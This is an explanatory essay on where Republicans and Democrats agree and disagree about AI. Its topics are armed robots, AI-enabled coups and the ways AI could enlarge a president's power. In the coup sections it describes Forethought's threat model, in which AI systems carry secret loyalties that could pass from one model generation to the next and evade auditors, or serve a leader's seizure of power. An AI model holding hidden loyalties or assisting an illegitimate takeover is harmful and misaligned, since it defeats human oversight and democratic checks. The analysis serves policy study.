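# AI threats and benefits on which Republicans and Democrats agree, and why they still disagree about what to do

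## The claim that some AI threats belong to no party

Republicans and Democrats in the United States broadly agree about some dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) but are deadlocked about what to do. Both say they fear armed robots in the wrong hands and a president whom nobody can check, and both want the cures and cheap energy that AI may bring. This agreement has not led to federal rules, and *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) called a consensus on federal regulation "almost unimaginable this year". *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026), published the same day in September, described a Congress without a shared response to the warnings, although senators of both parties were still negotiating in the Commerce Committee.

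In his short book *Liberty by Design* (May 2025), Jordan Ezra Fisher argues that fears about AI stand outside party politics. "Nobody wants their face eaten off by a robot attack dog," he writes in chapter 8, *The realpolitik AI*. He adds that nobody wants an executive that can seize unlimited power, and that everybody wants cures for diseases and nearly free energy and food. (The executive is the president and the departments, agencies and armed forces under the president's direction.) Fisher calls most of these issues "naturally bipartisan", but he says the solutions "are becoming politically coded", by which he means that people increasingly judge which side someone is on by the proposals they back.

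Fisher holds a doctorate in computational fluid dynamics and co-founded Standard AI, a company that, according to Qwoted's *Jordan Fisher*, equips shops to run without checkouts. By October 2025 he led an alignment team at the AI company Anthropic, according to the description of his talk, Y Combinator Startup Podcast's *Every AI Founder Should Be Asking These Questions* (2025). Alignment is the work of making AI systems do what people intend. His employer is relevant here because it later entered a dispute with the Pentagon over military AI.

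In the online edition of *Liberty by Design*, Fisher supposes that engineers succeed in controlling powerful AI, and asks what happens to a democracy whose companies and government offices no longer depend on human workers. At present, an official who wants something illegal done needs employees to do it, and they may refuse, resign or tell the press. Fisher calls these checks implicit guardrails because they restrain leaders although no statute requires them. He argues that once obedient software does the work, power rests with whoever leads the institution, and he extends the point to armies. He concludes that Congress and the courts need stronger oversight, with AI of their own, before the automation is complete.

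He does not think either party's programme would be enough on its own. If the country only regulates and slows AI, he expects it to lose the race with China. If it only automates the military and the executive branch, he expects leaders to gain power that citizens could never take back.

As Fisher words it, the claim about shared threats is close to a truism. No candidate campaigns for robot attacks, and the chapter cites no survey to show this, nor does it need one. Agreement about attempts to "seize unlimited power" is harder to establish, because the phrase already implies wrongdoing. A president's supporters seldom describe his boldest measures that way, while his opponents often do, so two people who both hate tyranny can disagree about whether they are looking at it. Fisher's claim that "everybody" agrees on the benefits is too strong even by his own account. The same chapter describes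 a degrowth movement that objects to the energy demands of data centers and distrusts rapid growth as such. He replies that AI could serve the movement's goals by freeing people from toil. That may persuade some of its members, but it is hardly evidence that they already agree.

### Four things people can agree on

A view has bipartisan agreement when majorities of both Republicans and Democrats hold it. Whether those are majorities of voters or of legislators matters a lot, and so does exactly what they agree on. People who "agree about AI" may be making any of four judgements.

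The one in Fisher's sentence concerns **harm**: the outcome would be bad. Agreement on this asks very little of anyone.

People can dread an outcome and still think it too unlikely, or too far off, to act on now. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning that the biggest AI companies were "gambling with our lives". President Donald Trump dismissed talk of existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival, as a "HOAX", according to *NPR Reports AI Safety Debate Becomes Political Flashpoint Ahead of Trump-Xi Summit* (2026), a digest of public radio coverage. Trump doubts that the threat is real, which is different from saying that human extinction would be tolerable. He thinks the real danger is that curbs on AI would lose the United States its lead over China.

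People who fear the same AI threat and think it is urgent may still disagree about the **remedy**, meaning the law, rule, treaty or institution that is supposed to reduce the harm. *Senator Bernie Sanders and Trump ally Steve Bannon unite* (Hale, 2026) reported that both men wanted more oversight of AI, though Sanders is far to the left and Bannon far to the right. Their agreement doesn't show that majorities of both parties agree, and "oversight" could mean anything from a published safety plan to a government veto over new models. Members of the same party can also disagree about the remedy. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) described Republicans who all wanted children to be safer online, but some would make platforms liable for harms while others preferred transparency rules and parental controls.

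The last disagreement is about **authority**, meaning which body should have the power to apply the remedy. House Speaker Mike Johnson, a Republican, held companies, rather than Congress, responsible for policing safety. Thirty-six state attorneys general, the states' chief legal officers, objected in 2025 to a proposed federal ban on state AI rules. Cohen Seglias' *Latest Developments in Efforts by State Attorneys General to Preserve Local Authority* describes that dispute as one about who should regulate, since even the industry accepted that someone should. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, took both sides in an interview for Bloomberg Government's *AI Bills Stall in GOP States Despite Lingering Safety Concerns*, saying he supports a federal standard, "but my job is to protect my constituents."

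Each of the four judgements often rests on the one before, but not always. Someone may doubt a danger and still back an easy precaution against it, and distrust of the proposed regulator may lead people to doubt the danger itself. Fisher faces the authority problem himself, because he wants protection from companies that abuse AI but warns that a government with direct control of AI would gain the means to consolidate its own power. He points out that rules about river pollution carry no such risk.

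### Who can act

Under the separation of powers, the Constitution divides federal power among three branches. Congress, made up of the House of Representatives and the Senate, writes the laws and decides what the government may spend. The president carries out the laws. Federal courts settle disputes under them and can strike down a statute or a presidential act that violates the Constitution. The president can veto a bill, but Congress can override the veto with a two-thirds vote in each chamber. People who fear an overpowered executive fear, in practice, that Congress and the courts will no longer be able to restrain the branch that controls the use of force.

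The president is also commander in chief of the armed forces. Congress raises and pays for those forces, writes the rules that govern them and has the sole power to declare war, but the president does not need its permission for each order. Service members swear an oath to the Constitution and must refuse plainly unlawful orders. Each president's weapons pass to the next president, who may well come from the other party. This is probably the best reason to expect people in both parties to share the fear, though they need some foresight to feel it while their own party holds the presidency.

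In November 2026, during Trump's second term, Democrats won both chambers of Congress. They will have at least 54 of 100 Senate seats and about 255 of 435 House seats, according to a House estimate reported in *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats* (Mesa, 2026). Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if all are present. From January 2027, any AI statute will therefore need either Trump's signature or many Republican votes to override his veto.

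Each of the fifty states has its own legislature, governor and courts. States hold the police power, a general power to regulate for health, safety and welfare, whereas the federal government has only the powers that the Constitution grants it. When state and federal law conflict, the Constitution's Supremacy Clause makes federal law prevail. Preemption occurs when a federal law overrides state laws on the same matter.

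The Congressional Research Service's *Federal Preemption* (2023) describes two ways federal law can displace state law. In express preemption, Congress writes into a statute that state laws on the subject must give way. In implied preemption, a court infers this from the statute's structure and purpose. The court may find that federal rules fill a whole field, as the Supreme Court has held of nuclear safety, or that state and federal law conflict, because nobody could obey both or because the state law obstructs what Congress set out to achieve. Judges look above all for Congress's purpose. They have sometimes presumed that Congress did not mean to displace the states' traditional powers, but they have applied that presumption unevenly, which leaves room for dispute. *Preemption*, from the National Association of Attorneys General (NAAG), ranks preemption cases among the most important that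 state attorneys general litigate.

The arguments over federal preemption of state law long predate AI. Supporters want one set of rules for businesses that sell nationwide, written by agencies with the relevant expertise. Opponents answer that states can try different policies and see which work, that citizens have more say over a state government than over the federal one, and that state courts compensate people whom federal regulators failed to protect.

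In November 2025, Trump declared that the country needed "one Federal Standard" for AI in place of separate rules in every state (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). According to *Just months after Trump warned states not to regulate AI* (Levy, 2026), he reasoned that fifty sets of rules would be too great a burden on an industry spending trillions of dollars in a race with China. A month later he signed an executive order that told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal grants from states with such laws. The White House said it would spare laws against fraud and laws protecting consumers and children.

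However, IA Magazine's *Trump Takes Aim at State Regulation of AI*, written for insurance agents, explained that the executive order neither invalidates state laws nor makes them easier to challenge. The Vermont Legislature's *POTUS Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for state legislators, added that Congress has never given the Federal Communications Commission clear authority over AI development, which leaves the commission little ground for overriding the states. To get one national standard, Trump needs enough votes in Congress to pass a statute.

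Anyone who writes such a standard also has to define what it covers. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. A robot dog carrying a rifle meets this definition if its software picks the target and shoots, but not if a soldier aims and fires the rifle by remote control. Frontier AI means the most capable general AI models at a given time, so the models it covers keep changing. Legislators tend to want a fixed number instead. The Next Web (2026) described a Republican state legislator's bill that applied only to companies using at least 10^26 floating-point operations, or single steps of arithmetic, to train a model. Such a threshold is easy to check, but it becomes outdated as training methods improve, because developers can then build a frontier model with less computation and stay below it.

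### How regulation came to look Democratic

Fisher traces the party divide over AI to the administration of Joe Biden, a Democrat, which began to lay foundations for regulation to keep the technology from bad actors. Its main step was an executive order of October 2023 that required developers of the largest models to report safety tests to the government. Fisher argues that this led the public to associate Democrats with regulation, AI safety and even degrowth, and that the right took the opposite side. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025. By early that year, Fisher writes, Republicans firmly supported deregulation, growth and open-source AI, which anyone may download and modify. He credits Democrats with wanting to prevent misuse and Republicans with wanting the country to stay competitive and grow rich.

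The outline is right, but the parties are less uniform than it suggests. When House Republicans put a ban on state AI regulation into a large budget bill in 2025, Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican representative from Georgia and a fierce partisan, called it "a violation of state rights". The Dispatch reported that the provision went on to divide Republicans in Congress. In Florida, the Republican speaker of the state House held up a Republican governor's AI bill, arguing that Trump wanted the federal government in charge. Levy found that both Republican-led and Democratic-led states were restricting chatbots in 2026. Fisher also leaves open what caused the partisan sorting. People may have copied their leaders, or Democrats and Republicans may have applied their existing views on regulating business to AI. In the second case, better messaging would not do much to undo the sorting.

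### What each kind of evidence can settle

No single method provides evidence on all four judgements. Polls can show whether majorities of both parties think an outcome would be bad, but judging how probable it is takes people who study weapons and the law. Experiments that vary a proposal's sponsor or price can show how people judge a remedy, but not whether it would work. A roll call in Congress records a decision about remedy and authority together, and it can mislead about the other judgements. For example, a member who fears AI a great deal may vote against a safety bill because of its preemption clause. Here is how the evidence bears on each of the four judgements in the case of armed robots.

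| Judgement | The question for armed robots | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Would it be bad if machines attacked civilians on one person's order? | Opinion surveys |
| Likelihood | Could someone assemble and command such a force, and would the law stop them? | Threat analysis and legal analysis |
| Remedy | Would a ban, or a rule that a human approves each attack, reduce the danger at a bearable cost? | Policy argument, and experiments on how people weigh proposals |
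| Authority | Should Congress, the president, the courts or the manufacturer set the limit? | The legislative record and disputes that reach a court |

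## Threat analysis: armed robots and the loss of soldiers who can refuse

A president who wanted to stay in office after losing an election would need thousands of people to help. Officers would have to pass on his orders, soldiers would have to surround the Capitol, police would have to arrest anyone who objected, and drivers and mechanics would have to keep them all moving. Soldiers and officials can check him by disobeying, resigning or reporting an unlawful order. If machines could do the same work without objecting, a leader might need only a handful of accomplices.

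### How reliably people refuse

Fisher's *Liberty by Design* lists some thirty implicit guardrails, many of which concern the use of force. Soldiers rarely agree to fire on civilians, especially their fellow citizens. They fear prosecution, and they want their families to be proud of them. Police officers sometimes let an offence go when enforcing the law would be unfair. Fisher also thinks would-be tyrants struggle to find good help because the most capable people tend to turn them down. Citizens don't want to die in wars, so a government has to offer them a cause worth fighting for.

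In 1983, Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at a Soviet early-warning center, told his superiors that a computer's report of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Fisher credits Petrov, his most famous example, with refusing to launch nuclear weapons at the United States, but Petrov had no launch order to refuse. The story supports the narrower point that a person in the chain of command can doubt what a machine reports.

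The record of soldiers facing civilians is mixed. At My Lai in Vietnam in 1968, American soldiers killed between 175 and 500 villagers, as War on the Rocks recounts. More would have died if a helicopter pilot, Hugh Thompson, had not landed several times to help the villagers and challenge the lieutenant giving the orders. In Beijing in 1989, Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters around Tiananmen Square. The government jailed him and sent other units, which opened fire. Fisher's comparison with Caesar, in *The realpolitik AI*, is also mixed evidence. Caesar could march on Rome because his army, which was entirely human, was loyal to him. But he had spent years earning that loyalty, whereas a commander might simply order a loyal robot army from a supplier.

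People also disagree about which refusals deserve praise. In June 2020 Trump threatened to send active-duty troops into cities where protests had turned violent, and his defense secretary, Mark Esper, publicly opposed this. Trump's critics saw Esper as protecting citizens from a misuse of the army, while Trump's supporters saw an appointee resisting an elected president who wanted to restore order under a law that earlier presidents had used.

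### The arithmetic of a secret

Fisher writes that conspiracies become exponentially harder to hold together as they grow. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a plot needs 100 people, and each independently has a 5% chance of exposing it. The chance that all of them keep quiet is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If machines take over the work of 95 of them, the chance that the remaining five all keep quiet is 0.95^5, or about 77%.

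The calculation assumes that people decide independently, but real plotters don't. They recruit friends and loyalists, who are less likely to talk. If each person's chance of exposing the plot is 1% instead of 5%, a group of 100 keeps the secret about 37% of the time. Plotters also watch one another. In the extreme case, where all 100 speak out or keep quiet together, a 5% chance of exposure means the plot stays hidden 95% of the time, and replacing most of them with machines gains the leader no extra secrecy.

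Research on coups suggests that soldiers' choices depend heavily on what they expect other soldiers to do. Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought explained this in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that soldiers want above all to avoid fighting each other and to end up on the winning side. Plotters therefore try to make success look inevitable. They seize a radio station and announce that the army is with them, or they gather the generals and declare that everyone present has agreed, counting on nobody to object. If Singh is right, human refusal protects a democracy mainly because each soldier expects the others to refuse.

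Robots running the same software would be more uniform still. If ten thousand copies of one model received the same order in the same circumstances, nearly all would obey or nearly all would refuse, and the outcome would depend almost entirely on how their makers had trained them.

### From obedient machines to a coup

Carl Shulman, a researcher on the long-term effects of AI, said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2024 that democracies avoid coups because rival factions each expect to do better by following the rules. A party that loses an election expects decent treatment and another chance to win, and armies under civilian control stay out of the contest. AI could upset this arrangement by suddenly replacing many of the people who would have refused to join a coup. Shulman argued that once machines make up most of the army and police, the survival of a constitution depends on the machines'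 loyalties.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, analyzes the threat in more detail. An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of power by a small group that uses AI for work that once needed many willing people. The paper assumes AI that outperforms the best human experts at weapons design, strategy and hacking, and that can control robots that can fully replace soldiers. It names three risk factors.

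One is singular loyalty, which means that an institution's AI systems openly obey its leader. In the paper's example, a country rushes to buy robot soldiers as tension with a rival grows. The head of state insists that, as commander in chief, he must be able to rely on their obedience. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody settles which comes first when the two conflict, so in some situations the robots will carry out an illegal order. The story is plausible because the leader has a respectable reason for his demand and nobody has to be planning a coup when the robots arrive.

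Another is secret loyalty, in which an AI system seems to serve the institution that uses it but actually works for somebody else. The authors worry most about executives at AI companies, because these companies increasingly use AI to develop new AI, and a hidden loyalty could pass from one generation to the next until it reached military systems. They conceded in 2025 that it would be very hard to give a prominent system a secret loyalty unnoticed, and that detection methods would improve. But they fear that auditors might be unable to detect hidden loyalties in the systems of a company far ahead of its rivals.

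The last factor is exclusive access, where a few people have much more capable AI than everyone else. They could use it to hack robots the army already owns, or to design and build their own weapons without workers who might reveal the plan. The second route doesn't depend on the army having automated anything. The factors also reinforce each other, since a leader with the best AI could ask it how to get loyal machines into the army.

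### Mistakes in war

People who fear armed robots may have several different dangers in mind, which surveys and politicians often treat as a single threat. The most familiar is that a weapon will kill the wrong people in war. Software might mistake a bus for a tank, or fail to detect that a soldier is surrendering, without anyone intending harm.

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive allows these weapons but requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander who chooses the place, the time and the kind of target may satisfy this requirement even if nobody approves each shot. Senior officials must review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the directive exempts some defensive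 systems, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review when the military need is urgent. Because the directive is the department's own policy, a later secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

In July, Tan (2026) wrote in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that nobody could agree on what "autonomous weapons" meant. Tan wanted the Pentagon to update its definitions instead of starting again.

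Armed robots already exist in several forms. A robot dog made by Ghost Robotics appeared with a rifle on its back at an Army trade show in 2021, and Chinese troops took rifle-carrying robot dogs to an exercise in Cambodia in 2024. Drones kill far more people. In Ukraine, some can steer themselves onto a target after a pilot has picked it, which makes them nearly autonomous weapons. Humanoid soldiers are at an earlier stage of development.

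The companies that build these machines also make a moral case for them. The Washington Examiner column *Should a robot decide who dies on the battlefield?* quotes a co-founder of Foundation, which is developing robot soldiers, who sees "a moral imperative to put these robots into war instead of soldiers". A co-founder of the weapons company Anduril asked in 2024 what was so moral about a landmine that can't tell a school bus from a Russian tank. He has a point, because armies already use weapons that kill without any judgment, and a machine that could recognise children would be an improvement. Testing would have to show whether a particular weapon can do so reliably against an enemy who is trying to fool it.

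A human who approves each attack may not provide much protection either. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a set of proposals from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that an operator with less than a few seconds to think becomes a rubber stamp. It proposes a minimum decision time, with waivers for commanders and exceptions for defenses that must react at once. An essayist in War Room (2026), the online journal of the US Army War College, doubts that human checking can keep up in high-intensity war, and compares it to the *I Love Lucy* episode in which two women wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt that keeps speeding up. A minimum decision time helps only if an army can wait that long. Under enough pressure, commanders may still formally require human approval after operators have stopped exercising judgment.

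### Robots in policing

Others worry about armed robots at home. In July 2016 a gunman in Dallas killed five police officers and then held out for hours inside a college building. Police fixed explosives to a bomb-disposal robot, drove it close to him by remote control and killed him. It was the first known case of American police using a robot to kill someone. The police chief said any other option would have put his officers in grave danger. The robot was not autonomous, since people made every decision, but the case showed that police could use a robot bought for bomb disposal as a weapon.

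San Francisco's elected supervisors voted in November 2022 to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed themselves a week later after protests. Nearly all the politicians on both sides were Democrats. By 2025 dozens of American police forces had robot dogs, which they used mostly to inspect suspected bombs and look inside buildings before officers went in. Most police drones carried cameras rather than weapons.

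In October 2022 Boston Dynamics and five other robot makers pledged not to put weapons on their general-purpose robots or help anyone else do so. Ghost Robotics did not sign. The pledge is voluntary, and its signatories said they did not object to existing technology that governments use for defense and law enforcement. The companies also can't control what a buyer attaches later. In 2023 US Marines fired a rocket launcher from a robot dog that appeared to be a model by Unitree, a Chinese company that had signed.

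Remote control can make police violence less or more likely. An operator in no danger has less reason to shoot out of fear, but a department may use force more readily when it risks only a machine. In both cases a person still holds the controls and can refuse. Policing in the United States is also divided among some 18,000 agencies, so a mayor could badly abuse a few armed robots without coming close to seizing the country. This limit does not apply to the president's control of federal agents.

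### A force loyal to one leader

No government is known to have a robot force that could take a capital without soldiers. But the United States is building institutions to buy and command autonomous weapons on a large scale. In July 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the creation of a single manager for unmanned offensive and defensive systems (Williams 2026, *Under new management*). In a speech at Quantico on September 30 he announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command (Peniston 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). It would be the military's twelfth combatant command, one of the top-level organisations through which the president and the defense secretary direct American forces. Each military service will also set up its own component for autonomous warfare (Myers and Tucker 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare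 Command*). The plan was still being worked out on December 2, when Vincent (2026) described new internal deadlines for it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

None of this amounts to a private army, since a combatant command has human officers at every level who can refuse an unlawful order. The military also has good reasons to put expertise in one place. The concern is that as each officer directs more machines, fewer people will be in a position to refuse the president's orders. Fisher expects financial incentives to encourage this shift. He points out that the American military costs over $800 billion a year and that machines could make it cheaper. He also notes that the government is such a valuable customer that AI companies will feel pressure to sell it systems that never reject an order. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon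 was partly about limits of this kind.

A measure against one of these dangers may have no effect on another, or may make it worse. More accurate and obedient weapons may kill fewer bystanders in war, but a would-be dictator also needs obedient weapons. Requiring a human to approve each attack offers little protection against a coup if that human is planning it. A ban on armed police robots would not cover the army's robots. So a poll showing that a large majority fears armed robots doesn't establish which of these measures people would support.

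### Would it work?

Someone who seizes the government still has to run the country, and soldiers can't operate every port, hospital and power station if people who hate the new ruler strike. Davidson raises this problem himself in the AXRP interview. In Ghana, he says, a military government became so unpopular throughout society that it handed power back to a more democratic one. His answer is that sufficiently powerful AI could replace the people who refuse to cooperate. That would work only if machines could do most civilian and military work. Until then, a general strike would remain a serious threat to any new regime.

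Davidson thinks a leader might succeed in a takeover with only 10% of a robot force secretly loyal to him, provided that the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. This is a problem for anyone who wants to build neutral robots, because a force designed to stand aside whenever the law is unclear would help whoever moved first.

Sceptics also doubt that full automation is near. Lindsay (2023) argues in the *Texas National Security Review* that war "at machine speed" "is just 10 years away, and it always will be", because the complexity and uncertainty of war frustrate ambitious plans to automate it. Shulman said in 2024 that the problem did not really apply to existing systems, because armies had no automated tanks and planes, or robots to maintain them. According to Forethought's paper, all the risk factors it describes depend on AI far more advanced than that of April 2025.

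They answer that a coup doesn't require a fully automated army. Some past coups succeeded with a few battalions that kept other forces from intervening. Competition between countries could also push armies to deploy robots before they have worked out adequate safeguards, and warnings about a coup would be easy to dismiss as speculation. Lindsay's objection is strong for war, but there is another reason to think it is weaker for coups. Guarding a few buildings and dispersing unarmed crowds is much easier than defeating a capable enemy, so machines might be able to do those jobs long before they can fight a war. A better reason for doubt is that robots need maintenance. AI software has improved enormously since 2024, but robots that fuel, repair and rearm other robots also depend on hardware and factories. As long as human technicians maintain the robots, they can refuse to, although there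 are far fewer of them than there were soldiers.

Perhaps AI could refuse unlawful orders itself. Fisher and Shulman both want this, and Shulman adds that the machines would also have to resist illegal reprogramming, since otherwise a leader could remove their ability to refuse before giving the order. But designers currently build military AI to follow instructions and make human operators responsible for keeping within the law, and few people would want a missile that could refuse orders. A short story in Fisher's book illustrates the difficulty. A general complains that an AI keeps refusing orders on ethical grounds and threatens its makers with a charge of treason if a soldier dies as a result. The company needs the contract, and a handful of employees quietly retrain the system to comply.

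It is also unclear what a law-abiding machine should do when nobody agrees on the law. Shulman mentions crises in Latin America in which the president and congress opposed each other, the supreme court backed one of them or was itself divided, and the army decided the outcome by choosing a side. A robot army would need instructions for such a crisis before it began, and each party would suspect that the instructions favored the other. Perfect obedience to the law also has a drawback. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, pointed out that the United States exists because some British subjects broke the law, and Davidson agreed that nobody should want machines to make today's rules permanent.

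### A route without a frequency

Threat analysis can show how a harm could happen, but not how often it will. Forethought counts more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, but very few happened in mature democracies and none used a robot army, so the historical rate is little help in estimating the risk in the United States.

When Filan asked Davidson for the probability of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, he said 10% but called the figure "very made up". His rough reasoning was that a coup would need two uncertain steps, such as an executive deciding to do something egregious and the technical plan then working. He gave each a 40% chance, which makes 16% for both. He then wondered whether the total should be higher, because a coup could come from a company or from the government. A reader who accepted the same argument but gave each step a 10% chance would get 1%. That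 sixteenfold difference is enough for two people to disagree about whether a law is needed this year.

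## Legal analysis: how AI could enlarge a president's power

A president could also gain dangerous amounts of power without a coup and without breaking the law. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, a lecture given on October 23, 2025, Alan Rozenshtein set out five ways this could happen. Rozenshtein teaches law at the University of Minnesota and was once a junior lawyer in the Justice Department's National Security Division. He argues that the law already lets presidents do far more than they have ever had the staff, time and information to do, and that AI could make up for those shortages. He thinks this would take only existing tools or ones a few years away, unlike the coups in Forethought's scenarios.

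Richard Nixon's aides drew up a list of his political enemies and wanted the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) to audit them. The leaders of the Treasury and the IRS declined, as Point of Order's *The Unitary Executive (Part I)* (2026) recounts. They believed they had their own duty to execute the law faithfully. Nixon was legally free to fire them, but no lawyer could have known whether he would, or whether their replacements would obey. Rozenshtein's analysis can likewise show what the Constitution, statutes and precedents permit a president to do with AI, but not what any president will do.

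### Emergencies that outlast the crisis

Presidents claim emergency powers directly from the Constitution or from statutes Congress passed in advance. Abraham Lincoln blockaded Southern ports on his own authority as commander in chief. Franklin Roosevelt closed every bank in 1933 under the Trading with the Enemy Act. Rozenshtein says courts usually defer to presidents in emergencies, citing the Supreme Court's acceptance of the internment of Japanese Americans and of Trump's first-term travel bans. Presidents were restrained because real emergencies were rare and temporary.

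AI could make emergencies constant by helping foreign attackers find weaknesses and strike at any time. In one example, an adversary uses AI to attack the power grid or the banks. Within hours, the president orders AI to monitor all network traffic and screen financial transactions. The attack is over in 48 hours, but nobody switches off the monitoring. The government's own AI may also assess the threats, so the president would control much of the evidence that an emergency exists.

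The old limit was already weak. By Rozenshtein's count, more than 40 national emergencies were in force in 2025, most of which few Americans could name. But he overstates how readily judges defer to presidents. He used Trump's tariffs as an example of emergency power, and four months later the Supreme Court struck them down. The Court held that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act gives a president no authority to impose tariffs, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs* (2026). Trump had justified the tariffs by declaring emergencies over drug trafficking and trade deficits, and the Court ruled against him 6–3 (Hickey, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*, 2026). In 2023 the Court had likewise stopped Biden from cancelling student debt under a law meant for national emergencies.

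Both presidents lost because the justices thought the statute in each case granted less power than the president claimed. That would be harder to argue after a real attack on the grid, when a president would be using emergency statutes for something close to their intended purpose. Court challenges also take time. Importers paid the tariffs for about a year before the ruling, and a year of monitoring everyone's network traffic would be difficult to undo.

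### When officials can punish every violation

The United States has thousands of criminal statutes and far too few people to enforce them all, so prosecutors choose cases, agencies set priorities and police officers overlook some violations. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges should normally stay out of an agency's decision not to enforce a law, because agencies must ration scarce resources. Rozenshtein points out that this scarcity also leaves room for leniency. If AI could detect every violation and start a case against every violator, a president could choose to end that leniency.

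His main example is immigration. Many people who overstay a visa live in the country for years because nobody looks for them, or because officers have more urgent cases. A president could tell the Department of Homeland Security to build one system that combines face recognition, camera networks, financial records and social media. The system would identify every overstayer and automatically issue an order for officers to act on. No supervisor would decide to pursue violent criminals first or to spare a sick parent. The president could say he was fulfilling his constitutional duty to "take Care that the Laws be faithfully executed".

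The total punishment would grow even if Congress changed nothing. Under a 1996 law, people who stay unlawfully for a year or more and then leave generally can't return for ten years. In a made-up example, 500,000 people have stayed that long, and officials find and deport 10,000 of them. Those deported face a combined 100,000 years of exclusion. Deporting all 500,000 would raise the total to 5 million years, fifty times as much. To keep the total at 100,000 years, Congress would have to cut the ten-year penalty to about ten weeks. Rozenshtein argues that legislators set harsh penalties assuming that officials would apply them mainly to serious cases. The fiftyfold figure is a maximum, since fewer people would stay unlawfully if they were certain to be caught.

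Finding people is also much easier than deporting them. Most are entitled to some legal process. *AI in Government*, a 2025 essay on Schneier on Security by the security expert Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders, describes a backlog of millions of immigration cases and an administration that was firing immigration judges. Until AI can lawfully do the judges' work too, a complete list of overstayers would mostly add to that backlog.

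Rozenshtein also suggests that a president might claim the Constitution requires total enforcement. Courts have given that idea little support. In 2023 the Supreme Court threw out a suit by Texas and Louisiana that sought to make the Biden administration arrest more immigrants, holding that the states had no standing to bring it. It will be hard to force a president to enforce everything, though one who wants to may be able to.

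There is a reasonable argument that AI could make law enforcement fairer by making it more consistent. Officers can use their discretion to be lenient with people who resemble them and severe with everyone else. Rozenshtein concedes that a system that treats identical violations identically might satisfy the constitutional guarantee of equal protection better than people do, and that due process might favor it if it made fewer mistakes. But this argument holds only if the president enforces the law against everyone. He could instead use AI to find everyone's violations and then prosecute only his opponents. Defendants rarely win claims of selective prosecution, because they must show that the government spared similar people for an improper reason. A president with a complete list of violations would therefore be more dangerous if he kept his discretion over whom to prosecute than if he gave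 it up.

### Persuasion without a staff

The First Amendment restricts how the government treats other people's speech, but it hardly limits what the government itself may say. Under this "government speech" doctrine, officials can choose which monuments to display and promote their policies as often as they like. Until recently, sending more messages required more writers, time and money, but AI can write a separate message for every citizen at almost no cost.

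Rozenshtein imagines a presidential scandal in 2027. A worried parent in Ohio sees AI-written posts that use fake local crime statistics to claim the congressional investigation threatens police funding. Her neighbor, a law student who cares about civil liberties, reads that the investigation is a partisan witch hunt. The AI system tests which messages work and revises them, while officials persuade social media companies to show fewer reports about the hearings. Rozenshtein compares the system to that of GoLaxy, a Chinese company whose software, according to leaked documents, monitors millions of posts a day and writes personalized replies.

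The law is stricter here than he implies. For decades, Congress has barred agencies from spending money on "publicity or propaganda" that it has not authorized, and government auditors apply this ban to material that hides its official source. In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), a unanimous Supreme Court held that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing speech. Officials may still try to persuade them, and the line between persuasion and coercion is hard to enforce. Republican-led states accused the Biden administration of crossing that line by pressing platforms to remove posts about COVID-19, but in 2024 the Court dismissed their case without deciding whether the administration had done so.

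A president's opponents, newspapers and advocacy groups can also use AI to write messages. The president would gain a lasting advantage only with much better AI than theirs or with influence over what the platforms show people. Of Rozenshtein's five mechanisms, this one probably depends most on the cooperation of companies.

### The double black box

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, coined the phrase "double black box" for AI that the government uses in secret. She explains the idea in *The Double Black Box*, a Just Security essay about her book of the same name. The outer box is national security secrecy, which keeps most people from learning what the government is doing. The inner box is the AI system, whose users and programmers often can't tell why it reached a recommendation. Even an official with every security clearance may therefore be unable to explain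 a decision to Congress.

In *Peering into the 'Double Black Box' of National Security and AI*, a review of the book, Faiza Patel (2025) of the Brennan Center, a legal research and advocacy institute, described the practical consequences. Government lawyers who must judge whether an operation is legal may struggle to trace the data behind an algorithm, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not learn that an intelligence report relied on AI, or that a weapon failed because of its software, and so may not know which incidents to investigate. Patel also notes Deeks's concern that a bipartisan consensus about beating China with AI gives Congress little interest in oversight, which weakens a check on the president.

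Secret operations used to take many people and a lot of time, which gave somebody a chance to object. Rozenshtein describes a scenario without that chance. At 3:47 a.m., a foreign AI probes the control systems of the East Coast's power grid. In about a second, the American military's AI goes beyond blocking the intruder and launches a cyberattack, using authority that commanders delegated in advance. Three minutes later, the attack has disrupted the other country's air defenses and power supply. An officer hears about it at 3:51 and the president at 7:30. Congressional leaders learn of it from CNN.

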